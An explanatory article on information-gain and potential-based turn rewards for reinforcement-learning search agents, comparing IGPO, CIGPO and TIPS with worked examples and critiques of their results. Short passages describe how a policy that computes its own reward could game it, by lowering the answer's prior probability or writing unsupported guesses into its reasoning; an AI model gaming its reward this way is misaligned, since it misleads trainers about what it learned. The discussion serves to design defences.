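# Information-gain and potential-based rewards for language-model agents, and why they under-reward early correct steps

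## Why agents are given a reward for each turn

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by looking things up. It writes a query, reads the results, reasons about them, and repeats this until it settles on an answer. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Usually the program scores only the final answer. An information-gain reward adds a score for each step, equal to how much that step changed the probability a language model assigns to the known correct answer. An older theory, potential-based reward shaping, describes when a designer can add rewards of this kind without changing which behaviour is best for the task. However, these added rewards can be close to zero for a correct early step.

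### Turns, rollouts and the outcome reward

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the question to the final answer, and is made up of turns. In *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) divide a turn into the agent's reasoning, a tool call (here a search query in a fixed format) and the tool's response. The last turn contains only the agent's reasoning and its answer, which it writes between two tags so that a program can extract it. The agents in this paper could search Google live and take at most ten turns. In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) let their agents retrieve from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia at most four times.

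The search engine, not the agent, produces the tool responses in this transcript. It would make no sense to train the agent to produce them, so the training loss covers only the agent's own tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, also excludes tool responses from the loss.

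Each training question comes with a reference answer, called the gold answer. The program compares the agent's answer with it, and the result is the outcome reward. This reward may be all or nothing, as with an exact match, or a word-overlap score called F1, which Wang and colleagues use. F1 is twice the number of words the two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. If the gold answer is "22 November 1610" and the agent writes "November 1610", F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. An answer in the wrong format gets a fixed negative reward instead.

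### What one reward at the end leaves out

The outcome reward is a single number for a whole series of decisions, so it does not show which of them deserve credit. Reinforcement learning researchers have long called this the credit-assignment problem. A search agent may reach the right answer despite needless searches, or, as Xie and colleagues point out, a wrong one because of a single early mistake that no later turn can repair. A well-targeted query and an irrelevant one in the same rollout get the same reward. This problem is the motivation for *IG-Search* (2026), another method that rewards individual searches.

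Wang and colleagues print a rollout in which the agent searched correctly but answered wrongly. The agent was asked which of two films, *College Lovers* or *The Dixie Flyer*, had the younger director. It looked up the films and then found the two directors' birth dates, but reasoned that the man born earlier was the younger one. The outcome reward was zero, and training on that reward alone would discourage the search for the birth dates along with the reasoning error.

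*CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence over several turns, sorted 3,972 rollouts by result and added up the information gain in each. The mean total was 4.06 for the 1,811 correct rollouts and 2.10 for the 1,251 that ended in a wrong answer. Another 520 broke the required format, so their answers scored nothing, but their mean total was 2.97. Failed rollouts, then, had often moved toward the right answer. However, easier questions may produce both higher gains and more correct answers, a possibility the paper raises. The rollouts also came from models trained to increase information gain, so it is hardly an independent measure of good searching.

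The problem grows with the length of the rollout. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts typical web-browsing tasks at 10 to 30 turns and software-repair tasks at 20 to more than 100, with hundreds of thousands of tokens in the longer ones. In a rollout that long, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Most published tests of information-gain rewards are at the short end of this range. They train small open models to answer factual questions in a handful of searches.

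### How training turns a reward into an update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible next action. For a language model, the action is the next token. Policy-gradient methods have the policy produce some rollouts. For each token the policy wrote, they compute the change in the model's parameters that would make that token more probable in that place, then multiply the change by a number. The token becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Nearly all debate about rewards is about what this number should be.

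One candidate is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from the present turn to the end. It leaves out rewards from earlier turns, since the present turn cannot have caused them. With rₜ for the reward at turn t, the return-to-go is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose an agent searches three times, answers in the fourth turn and receives an outcome reward of 1. With γ = 1, every turn has a return-to-go of 1. With γ = 0.9, the answer turn has 1, the third search 0.9 and the first search 0.73. The discount separates the turns only by position, so a useless third search gets a higher return than an essential first one. Wang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both set γ to 1.

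The return-to-go is a noisy measure of how good an action was, because much of it depends on the question and on luck. If the agent gets a certain question right nine times in ten, another success is little evidence of what it did differently this time. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the return they expected. The difference is called the advantage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, and can make single updates much less erratic, if the baseline depends only on the situation and not on the action the policy then took.

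Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns its baseline by training a critic, a second model that reads the transcript up to any token and predicts the return from there. PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. It compares each token's probability under the new and old policies, and once the ratio has moved past a set margin in the desired direction (20 per cent in Xie and colleagues' runs), that token stops contributing to the update.

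A good critic would partly solve the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a rollout succeeds, with a return of 1. Tokens that the agent wrote while the critic predicted 0.3 get an advantage of 0.7, while tokens it wrote after a lucky find had raised the prediction to 0.9 get only 0.1. But good critics are hard to obtain. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the critic is usually about as large as the policy, which requires memory and computing time, and it must learn to predict accurately at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

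That paper's own method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without a critic. The policy attempts the same question several times, and the group's average reward is the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where Rᵢ is its outcome reward. The size of the group varies a good deal: 64 rollouts in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in Wang and colleagues' experiments, 5 in the GRPO runs that Xie and colleagues used for comparison.

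GRPO is popular and takes little compute, but the lack of turn-level information hurts it most because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If one rollout in a group of sixteen is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, while each of the others gets roughly −0.25. The update therefore strongly reinforces everything the agent did in the correct rollout, including pointless searches.

When all sixteen rollouts for a question score the same, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This happens with very easy and very hard questions. Wang and colleagues tracked the share of groups with identical scores when they trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO, and found it substantial, especially for the smaller model. This is a problem because a weak agent has the most to learn from the questions it never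 gets right, and some of its sixteen attempts may have come much closer than others.

### Reading off the probability of the right answer

A trainer who wants to reward single turns needs a way to judge them. People can label good and bad steps, and a reward model can learn from the labels, but labels are expensive. A program can also restart the agent repeatedly from the middle of a rollout and count how often it succeeds, but a stable estimate takes many extra rollouts, and in a live environment this means repeating real tool calls. Information-gain methods instead use the gold answer already stored with the question and a language model's ability to assign a probability to any text at any point in the transcript.

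Teacher forcing gives this probability. Normally a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Under teacher forcing, a program instead appends the gold answer to the transcript up to the end of some turn and runs the model over the whole text. The program then reads off the probability of each answer token given the transcript and the answer tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the model, at that point in its search, would have written exactly this answer. Because the product can become extremely small, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

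If a model gives the three tokens of a gold answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01, and its natural logarithm is about −4.6. A six-token answer with the same probabilities twice over would get −9.2, which is lower only because the answer is longer. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the logarithm by the number of tokens. This gives about −1.5 in both cases, the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities (about 0.22).

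Dividing by the length of the gold answer changes little within a question, because that length is the same after every turn and the turns' ranking by reward doesn't change. It matters when rewards from different questions are put on one scale.

This calculation does not depend on the agent's final answer. Even a rollout that ends in a mistake has a probability of the gold answer after each turn, and sixteen failed rollouts on one question will generally have sixteen different sets of these probabilities. This makes the method attractive when every rollout on a question fails, because GRPO with an outcome reward then provides no training signal.

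### An example rollout

Suppose the question is "In what year was the director of film X born?" In turn 1 the agent searches for the film and finds the director's name. In turn 2 it runs nearly the same search and finds nothing new. In turn 3 it searches for the director and finds the year of birth. It then answers correctly. A second rollout of the same question finds nothing useful in any of its searches and ends with a wrong guess.

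After each turn, a model called the scorer uses teacher forcing to compute the average log-probability of the gold answer. This average is the transcript's potential at that point, and a turn's information-gain reward is how much the potential changes over that turn. The values below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Point in the rollout | Potential, successful rollout | Gain of the turn | Potential, failed partner |
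|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −5.0 | | −5.0 |
| After turn 1 (finds the director) | −4.9 | 0.1 | −5.0 |
| After turn 2 (repeats the search) | −4.9 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| After turn 3 (finds the year) | −0.3 | 4.6 | −5.0 |

The scorer's probability per token is 0.7 per cent at the start and after two turns, then rises to 74 per cent after the third.

With an outcome reward of 1 for the successful rollout and 0 for the failed one, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO therefore gives every turn of the successful rollout an advantage of +1, including the repeated search, and every turn of the failed rollout an advantage of −1. Information-gain rewards differ by turn, with zero for the repeated search and a large reward for turn 3.

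They also give turn 1 almost no credit, even though the agent needed the director's name from that turn to look up the birth year in turn 3. Turn 1 is a bridge step, meaning it found a fact that the agent needed to find the answer but that did not itself reveal the answer. Its gain is 0.1 out of a total of 4.7, about 2 per cent, and only 0.1 more than the gain from a search that achieved nothing.

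Rewards in real rollouts can be less lopsided. Wang and colleagues show one rollout for a question about the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp, a German noblewoman. The agent first looked up Augusta Marie herself, and the gain was −0.39. They count this as a failed retrieval, which seems harsh for a sensible first step. The second search, also a bridge step, found the mother's name and gained 0.45. That is more than half of the 0.78 gained by the third search, which found the mother's date of birth.

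## Computing the reward from the policy's own probability of the right answer

The gains in the Holstein-Gottorp rollout were computed with the same model that did the searching. Wang and colleagues' method, information gain-based policy optimization (IGPO), uses the current policy as the scorer, so training needs no second model and no labels beyond the gold answers. IGPO keeps most of GRPO but adds a reward for every search turn and gives each turn its own advantage.

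The method has two versions. The 2025 version rewards the change in the gold answer's probability. The 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, rewards the change in the answer's log-probability and normalises the rewards differently. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of what matters in training search agents, describes the later version. Other papers have tested the earlier one, so the difference between versions may explain some conflicting results.

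### Scoring the transcript after each turn

After each search turn, a program appends the gold answer to the transcript in the format the agent would have used: a short reasoning block with the stub sentence "Now there's enough information to answer", then the gold answer between the answer tags. Without this wrapper, the score would mostly reflect formatting, because the policy normally begins to reason after a page of search results and would give almost any bare answer a tiny probability. The stub makes an answer the natural next thing to write, so the score measures how likely the agent would be to give the gold answer if it had to stop searching now.

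For a gold answer a with L tokens, the potential after turn t is then

Φₜ = (1/L) · Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | question, transcript up to turn t, earlier answer tokens)

where π is the policy's probability and the sum runs over the L tokens. The reward for a search turn is the change in this number:

rₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

For the first turn, Φ₀ is the score given only the question. The answer turn has no information gain, and its reward is the outcome reward.

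The choice of log-probability over probability matters most when the answer is still unlikely. A tenfold rise counts the same on the log scale whether it starts at 0.1 per cent or at 10 per cent. In the example rollout about the film director, the bridge step in turn 1 raises the potential by 0.1, as the answer's probability goes from 0.67 to 0.74 per cent. This step contributes 2 per cent of the rollout's total gain on the log scale but 0.1 per cent on the probability scale.

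Wang and colleagues found that switching from probability to log-probability raised the average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 59.4 to 60.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 48.0 to 48.9 for the 3-billion-parameter model. They credit the numerical stability of logarithms. The improvement is small but appears at both sizes, and each setting has only one result, with no measure of variation across training runs.

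### Why the reward must not carry a gradient

Because the policy computes its own reward, the reward depends on the parameters being trained. By default, training software would include this dependence in the gradient and adjust the parameters to increase the reward directly. The policy could then improve its score without searching any better, either by learning to predict the gold answer from whatever transcript it had or by learning to make the gold answer less likely before a turn so that its probability rose more over the turn.

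IGPO prevents this with a stop-gradient, which tells the software to treat the reward as a fixed number. The reward then affects training only as a multiplier on the tokens the agent wrote, as in any policy-gradient method. The scorer still changes slightly with each update because it is the policy being trained, so it may score the same transcript differently afterward.

### Scoring all turns in one pass

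A rollout with nine searches needs ten scores, one for the question alone and one after each search. IGPO changes the attention mask to compute all ten in a single run, instead of running the model ten times over ever longer transcripts.

In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, each token draws on other tokens through a mechanism called attention, and a table called the mask sets which tokens it can draw on. Normally, these are only the tokens before it. The model's internal results for turn 1 are therefore the same whether or not turns 2 to 9 follow, so computing them ten times would be wasteful. The program can instead add a wrapped copy of the gold answer for each scoring point and extend the mask. The copy for turn 2 can then draw on the question, turns 1 and 2, and its own earlier tokens, but not on later turns or other copies. Each copy also needs the position numbers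 it would have had if the transcript had ended at its scoring point.

GRPO-style training already runs the model over every finished rollout to recompute the probabilities of the agent's tokens, and IGPO adds the gold answers to that run. Wang and colleagues estimate that this increases the run's arithmetic by about 0.1 per cent, and the run takes less than 5 per cent of a training step. Their estimate seems to count a single answer of about ten tokens. If a 10,000-token transcript had nine copies of the answer, each 30 tokens long including its wrapper, the addition would be closer to 5 per cent of the run, which is still a small part of the training step.

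Measured overhead can be higher. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds a different training method on the same gains and uses the single-pass approach. Scoring took about 164 seconds of a 525-second step, but the whole step took only 15 seconds longer than GRPO's, largely because the trained agents wrote shorter rollouts. These agents searched a local index, whereas sampling rollouts with live Google searches took up 83 per cent of each step for Wang and colleagues, which makes any other overhead look small.

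### From rewards to advantages

Information gains and outcome rewards are on different scales, because F1 lies between 0 and 1 while a log-probability has no lower limit. *CIGPO*, whose formula does not divide by the answer's length, recorded gains between −17 and +29. IGPO therefore normalises the two separately. For each question, it pools the gains from all search turns in the sixteen rollouts, subtracts their mean from each gain and divides by their standard deviation. It does the same for the sixteen outcome rewards.

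The first version of IGPO normalized gains and outcome rewards in one pool, which lets a large log-scale gain shrink the difference between right and wrong answers. For the example rollout and its failed partner, the pool contains six gains (0.1, 0.0, 4.6 and three zeros) and two outcome rewards (1 and 0). The gain of 4.6 raises the standard deviation to 1.5, so the correct answer gets +0.19 and the wrong one −0.47. With separate pools they get +1 and −1, a gap three times as large.

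Separate normalisation raised the average F1 from 58.7 to 59.4 at 7B and from 47.6 to 48.0 at 3B. Wang and colleagues made this comparison with probability-based gains, where the scales differ less. They did not test log-probability gains with joint normalisation because they expected the scale mismatch to ruin the results. *CIGPO* provides some evidence for this. In a preliminary run with joint normalisation, the gains lost nearly all their variation and only 2 per cent of outputs were correct. But that run also cut off all gains beyond ±0.5, so normalisation may not have been the main cause.

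IGPO then adds up the normalised rewards from each turn to the end of the rollout. This is the return-to-go with γ = 1, and it becomes the advantage of every token the agent wrote in that turn. In the example the figures are:

| Turn | Reward | Normalised reward | Advantage | Advantage in the failed partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finds the director) | 0.1 | −0.40 | +2.38 | −2.38 |
| 2 (repeats the search) | 0.0 | −0.46 | +2.78 | −1.92 |
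| 3 (finds the year) | 4.6 | +2.24 | +3.24 | −1.46 |
| 4 (answers) | 1.0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Turn 1's own normalised reward is −0.40, because its gain of 0.1 is below the group's average. Training on that reward alone would discourage the search that found the director. Adding the later rewards to get the return-to-go raises the value to +2.38. But the return-to-go is less good at separating useful turns from useless ones, since the repeated search ends up with a higher advantage than the bridge step.

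The rest of the update follows GRPO, with the same clipping and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each batch contains 512 rollouts, sixteen for each of 32 questions, and is used for only one update. The new and old policies are therefore still the same when the update is computed, so clipping has almost no effect.

### Results in the original experiments

Wang and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with live Google searches and at most ten turns. They tested the models on seven sets of factual questions. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA mostly need a single fact. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle have multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA were outside the training domain. The table gives the average F1 over all seven sets.

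| Reward used in training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

With the 7B model, IGPO improves on GRPO by an average of 11.0 points on the four multi-hop datasets and 4.6 on the three others. With the 3B model, the averages are 19.4 and 12.9. This pattern fits the idea behind the method, since a reward for individual turns ought to help more when a question takes more turns. IGPO scored below GRPO on only 3.6 per cent of the test questions.

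Among the other algorithms run under the same settings in the 7B comparison, PPO reached 51.5, slightly below GRPO, so its critic did not solve the credit-assignment problem here. Computing the reward from the policy's probability of the gold answer worked far better. The paper also lists DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent with an outcome reward, at 53.9, but that figure comes from DeepResearcher's own paper, so the comparison is less direct.

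Either reward on its own does much worse than both together, especially for the small model. Wang and colleagues attribute the large improvement at 3B to the many groups in which all rollouts score the same and GRPO learns nothing. That can only be part of the explanation, because training on information gain alone also avoids identical scores, yet it brought the 3B model only 2.3 points above GRPO. This is probably because information gain rewards only searching, and gives the agent no reason to write a good final answer once it has the evidence or to keep to the required format. The outcome reward encourages both, but it provides little signal while the agent's searches keep failing. If so, each reward makes the other more useful, which would explain why combining them adds so much more than the sum of their separate gains.

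The paper reports that IGPO lowered the policy's uncertainty about the gold answer over a rollout more than GRPO did. IGPO's reward is based on nearly the same quantity, so this result confirms that the training worked as intended but adds little evidence that the agents search better. The F1 scores are better evidence because they depend on answers the agent wrote without access to the gold answer.

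### Results from other groups

Other groups have found much smaller improvements. Chen and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and with the first version of IGPO, using sixteen rollouts per question, up to six tool calls and a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The scores below are exact-match percentages on the four multi-hop sets.

| Model | GRPO | IGPO (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.19 | 43.43 |
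| Qwen3-8B | 46.76 | 47.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.02 | 44.88 |

The version's age does not explain this. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the first version already beat GRPO by 6.8 points at 7B, and the later changes added only 1.5. Chen and colleagues blame the single pool for normalisation and sums that grow with the number of remaining turns, but the original experiments had both features and still showed a large improvement.

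Chen and colleagues presented a rival method and ran IGPO with its published settings, which may not suit their environment. Their outcome reward was exact match, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, whereas Wang and colleagues used F1. Chen and colleagues' agents also had fewer turns and a different search engine. Neither paper tests which of these differences matters.

A second comparison is somewhat more favourable to IGPO. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain to decide which unfinished rollouts to continue, and includes IGPO as a baseline with five rollouts per question and at most four turns. IGPO averaged 36.3 per cent exact match at 3B and 41.7 at 7B over the same seven sets. Search-R1, a search agent trained only on outcomes, averaged 32.5 and 38.4. GiGPO, which compares actions that different rollouts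 took from the same state, scored slightly higher than IGPO, at 37.0 and 42.8.

Zhang and colleagues also gave IGPO a sixth rollout per question. With the 3B model, its average score on the multi-hop sets rose from 28.1 to 30.4. The score on Bamboogle, a small set, rose by 4.8 points, while the score on 2WikiMultihopQA fell by 0.4. If one more rollout can shift results this much, differences of one or two points between methods are hard to interpret.

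Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *IG-Search* compared its average F1 of 51.8 at 3B with IGPO's published 48.9, although it used five rollouts, at most five turns and a Wikipedia index. The paper calls the index a weaker retriever than Google, but many of these questions were written from Wikipedia, so the index may have been an advantage. The paper left the comparison out of its main results because the training data also differed.

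Together, these tests suggest that IGPO can help a great deal but that the benefit depends heavily on the setup. A designer with a fixed document index and a short turn limit may not get the eight-point gain that Wang and colleagues found with a 7B model.

### The snowball-error argument

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that maximising information gain reduces wrong answers. They build on *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (Gan, Liao and Liu, 2025), which treats each written reasoning step as an imperfect record of a hidden thought. The information loss at a step is the uncertainty about the thought that remains after reading the text. It is zero if the text fully determines the thought. The snowball error, S, is the sum of these losses over the steps.

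The argument has three steps. The first takes a theorem from Gan and colleagues and applies it to the final answer. For a rollout of T turns with |A| possible final answers,

P(wrong answer) ≥ (S/(T − 1) − C₁) / log(|A| − 1)

where C₁ is a small constant. A large snowball error thus guarantees a certain rate of wrong answers.

The next assumption is that a turn's expected information gain is at most f(information loss), where f is convex and never increases, so turns that express their thoughts badly cannot have a large information gain on average. Over a limited range, f lies on or below a straight line, C₂ − β · (information loss), where C₂ and β are constants.

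Finally, adding this up over the T − 1 search turns and rearranging gives, in expectation,

S ≤ ((T − 1) · C₂ − total information gain) / β

A higher total gain therefore reduces an upper bound on the snowball error, and a smaller snowball error reduces a lower bound on the rate of wrong answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward is "theoretically grounded".

This conclusion is too strong. The argument needs to establish the connection between reward and error, but its middle step assumes it. The paper gives an intuition for this assumption, that clear reasoning produces better queries, but neither derives nor measures it. An agent whose muddled reasoning happens to produce a good query would be a counterexample. The assumption as stated even allows f to be constant, in which case β is zero and the last inequality disappears.

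Even if the assumption holds, the result concerns only the minimum possible error rate. If that minimum falls from 30 to 10 per cent, an agent could still be wrong 60 per cent of the time.

The borrowed theorem has two problems of its own. Gan and colleagues define an error as a failure to recover the hidden thought from the text. This differs from a wrong final answer, because an agent can clearly express a mistaken thought. Their proof also assumes that the text reveals less and less about the thought as the steps go on. They support this with experiments in which three models reasoned through school mathematics problems from GSM8K without tools. But a search agent receives new documents at every turn, so its reasoning may not become steadily less clear.

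The most important limitation for a designer is that the bound contains only the total gain. The gains in a rollout always add up to the last potential minus the first, which is 4.7 in the example, however they are split across turns. The inequality would be the same if the whole 4.7 arrived as one reward at the end. So the theory doesn't support giving credit turn by turn, which is what distinguishes IGPO from an outcome reward, and the support for doing so comes from the experiments.

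### CIGPO's frozen scorer and separate turns

*CIGPO* uses the same kind of reward but changes two parts of the method. Its scorer is a frozen copy of the starting model, which GRPO-style training often already keeps in memory to penalise the policy for drifting from it. Each turn also receives only its own normalised gain, with no return-to-go, so the outcome reward affects only the answer turn.

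In the example rollout, this second change lowers the bridge step's advantage from +2.38 under IGPO to −0.40 (before weighting) under CIGPO, even though the rollout succeeded and could not have done so without that step. Under CIGPO, a search turn gets no credit for a later search that it made possible, nor for the correct answer at the end. This makes the credit easy to interpret, but it does nothing to correct for small early gains.

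The task in the paper is also simpler than web search. The agent chooses which documents to read from a fixed pool and takes at most three turns. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. The weight on information gain rose from 0.1 to 0.3 over 200 updates so that the model could learn the required format first.

After 50 updates, CIGPO and GRPO were level, with F1 scores of 0.429 and 0.430. GRPO then collapsed, as the share of its outputs that broke the format rose from 21 per cent to 90 per cent at update 100 and to 100 per cent by update 150. Every rollout now received the same penalty of −2, so all advantages were zero and the policy could not recover. CIGPO's F1 kept improving and reached 0.518 at update 200, but its exact-match score fell from 0.242 to 0.150 over the second half of training.

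The main benefit was stability, but the experiment made GRPO unusually fragile. Memory limits restricted each group to two rollouts, so two format errors were enough to remove the outcome signal for a question. With sixteen rollouts, a few correctly formatted ones could have kept training going. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that any reward that varied between turns might have prevented the collapse, whether or not it measured information gain.

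Each method was run only once, and no run changed just one component, so the results cannot show whether the frozen scorer helped. In principle it has a clear advantage, because it gives the same documents the same score at update 200 as at update 1. IGPO's scorer changes with every update, so its rewards can change even when the agent's searches stay the same.

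## Using a frozen or lagged copy of the model as the scorer

The changes in IGPO's scorer can greatly affect the reward. Suppose a page of search results raises the gold answer's probability from 1 to 50 per cent early in training. Later, the policy may be better at guessing the answer from the question alone, so the same page raises the probability only from 20 to 50 per cent. On the log scale, the gain has fallen from 3.9 to 0.9, although the agent searched just as well.

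Changing the scorer at every update does little harm in GRPO, which compares each rollout only with others scored by the same version of the model. It matters more in PPO, because the critic learns to predict returns over many updates, so its predictions are always somewhat out of date.

### Frozen, lagged and current scorers

A frozen copy of the starting model, as in CIGPO, keeps the scores consistent, but the policy gradually moves away from it. *NOVER* (2025) reports problems this drift can cause in a related method, which has no search tool and rewards a model for reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely. When the scorer did not follow the policy, some runs produced increasingly long, garbled reasoning and others produced almost none. Moving the scorer a tenth of the way toward the policy every 100 updates greatly reduced both problems, though very long reasoning still returned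 occasionally until the reward was also changed.

A lagged scorer is a compromise between a permanently frozen copy of the policy and the current policy. The trainer keeps the copy fixed for a set number of updates, which gives the critic time to learn to predict the rewards. It then replaces the copy with a newer one, so the scorer never falls too far behind the policy.

Designers disagree about how much lag is best. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses the policy itself as the scorer, like IGPO. ECA, the method in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), copies the policy before every batch, which is almost the same. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep the starting model for the whole run. They found little difference when they used a checkpoint from 200 updates later.

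The agent can still influence its own score when the scorer is a frozen copy. The transcript includes the agent's reasoning, so writing down a correct guess can raise the gold answer's probability even if no document supports it. Wang and colleagues designed ECA to avoid this by showing the scorer only the question and the retrieved documents.

### How TIPS computes the reward

Xie and colleagues' method, TIPS (Turn-level Information-Potential Reward Shaping), uses a lagged teacher and PPO. It differs from IGPO in how it computes the potential, because many questions have several accepted answers. The teacher gives each accepted answer a probability by teacher forcing, and the potential is the logarithm of their sum:

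Φ(S) = log Σₘ p(Aₘ | S)

Here S is the transcript so far, p is the teacher's probability, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the accepted answers. The sum is roughly the probability that the teacher would give one of the accepted answers.

Suppose a question accepts both "New York City" and "NYC", and the teacher gives each a probability of 10 per cent. The agent then finds a page that uses only the full name. The probabilities become 38 and 2 per cent, so their sum doubles from 20 to 40 per cent and the potential rises by 0.69.

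However, the pseudocode in Xie and colleagues' appendix averages the logarithms of the answers' probabilities instead of taking the logarithm of their sum. In the New York example, this average falls by 0.14 because the page made one spelling less likely, so the same search would lose reward. The two rules agree only when a question has a single accepted answer, and the paper's compute estimate assumes two per question. Anyone reproducing TIPS would need to check which rule the code uses.

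Neither rule divides by the length of the answer. IGPO normalises the gains within each question, but TIPS puts all questions on one scale, which means long answers can produce larger rewards. A single unlikely token can also dominate the score. *RLPR* (2025), which uses likelihoods to reward general reasoning, warns that longer reference answers are more likely to contain such a token. If the token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent, the log-probability of the whole answer rises by 2.3, even though the answer remains very unlikely.

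The reward for turn k is the change in potential, multiplied by a constant α:

Δₖ = α · [Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)]

where Sₖ is the transcript after turn k, including the search results. The program adds this reward at the end of the turn, and all other tokens get zero until the outcome reward arrives. Xie and colleagues prove that such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential is zero at the end of the rollout.

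### How PPO uses the reward

PPO needs an advantage for every token. TIPS computes it with generalised advantage estimation, which has two settings, the discount γ and a number λ. λ sets how far the estimate relies on the rewards received rather than the critic's predictions of them. Xie and colleagues set both to 1, so a token's advantage is its return-to-go minus the critic's prediction at that point. Every token in a turn has the same return because the turn's reward comes after all of them.

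With α = 0.1, the three searches in the example rollout receive rewards of 0.01, 0 and 0.46, and the correct answer receives 1. The return-to-go is 1.47 for the bridge step, 1.46 for the repeated search, 1.46 for the search that finds the year and 1 for the answer. The teacher scores the bridge step and the repeated search almost equally, so any substantial difference between them has to come from the critic.

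A good critic could give the bridge step more credit than the repeated search. If the critic predicts a return of 0.7 from the question alone and 1.1 once the transcript contains the director's name, the bridge step has an advantage of 0.77 and the repeated search 0.36. IGPO, which has no critic, gave the repeated search the higher advantage.

### What TIPS achieved

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA for up to 500 updates. An agent could make up to four searches, each returning three passages. The table shows average exact match, in per cent, across the same seven question sets used to test IGPO.

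| Training method | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only, PPO | 37.28 | 30.15 |
| Outcome reward only, GRPO | 28.54 | 30.86 |
| Rule-based turn rewards, PPO | 29.49 | 28.19 |
| TIPS | 41.71 | 33.60 |

With the 7B model, TIPS beat PPO by 4.4 points, a relative improvement of 11.8 per cent according to the paper's abstract. Nearly all of the gain comes from multi-hop questions. On the four multi-hop sets, TIPS beat PPO by an average of 7.0 points at 7B and 6.0 at 3B. On the other three sets, the average gains were 1.0 point at 7B and less than 0.1 at 3B. IGPO showed a similar pattern.

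The rule-based rewards are a useful comparison because they also arrive at every turn. At 7B, the agent received a small reward for each search that ran without an error. At 3B, it received a larger reward if an accepted answer appeared in the results. Both versions of these rewards did worse than PPO with no turn rewards, so extra feedback alone does not explain TIPS's gain. The comparison is imperfect because these rules reward every working search, which may encourage the agent to search more than it needs to.

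TIPS also trained more steadily than GRPO and PPO. With the 7B model, GRPO collapsed between updates 320 and 350, and PPO stopped improving after about 400. PPO's scores on multi-hop questions had fallen earlier in training and only partly recovered. Some of TIPS's lead may therefore come from PPO's decline, and the gap might be smaller if TIPS were compared with PPO's best checkpoint.

GRPO's score in particular looks too low. Xie and colleagues gave it half of PPO's learning rate and a far tighter limit on gradient size to prevent collapse. In the ECA experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the same two models with GRPO and an outcome reward, using eight rollouts per question and up to three searches. The models reached 37.82 at 7B and 37.19 at 3B on the same seven sets. RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, reached 40.56 at 7B, also with only an outcome reward.

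These scores are not strictly comparable, because the two groups trained on different amounts of data and Wang and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using a separate set of questions. Still, outcome-only training came within about a point of TIPS at 7B and beat it by more than three points at 3B. The TIPS experiments show a fairly convincing advantage over PPO, but the 13-point lead over GRPO reflects the weakness of that GRPO run more than the benefit of turn rewards.

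Xie and colleagues report 41.71 for TIPS at 7B, but 40.93 in their ablations, which vary one part of the method at a time. If the two figures come from separate runs of the same method, differences of less than a point mean little.

TIPS also improved on PPO for three other models. Average exact match rose from about 45.1 to 48.4 for Qwen3-4B, from 40.3 to 45.4 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 30.1 to 40.3 for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. The improvement appears in all five models, which span two model families.

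### Harder research questions

Xie and colleagues also tested their agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The 7B model scored 4.10 per cent with TIPS, 3.61 with GRPO and 1.24 with PPO. Qwen3-4B did better, scoring 9.40 with TIPS and 6.75 with PPO. The relative gains over PPO are large, but even the best agent failed on more than 90 per cent of the questions.

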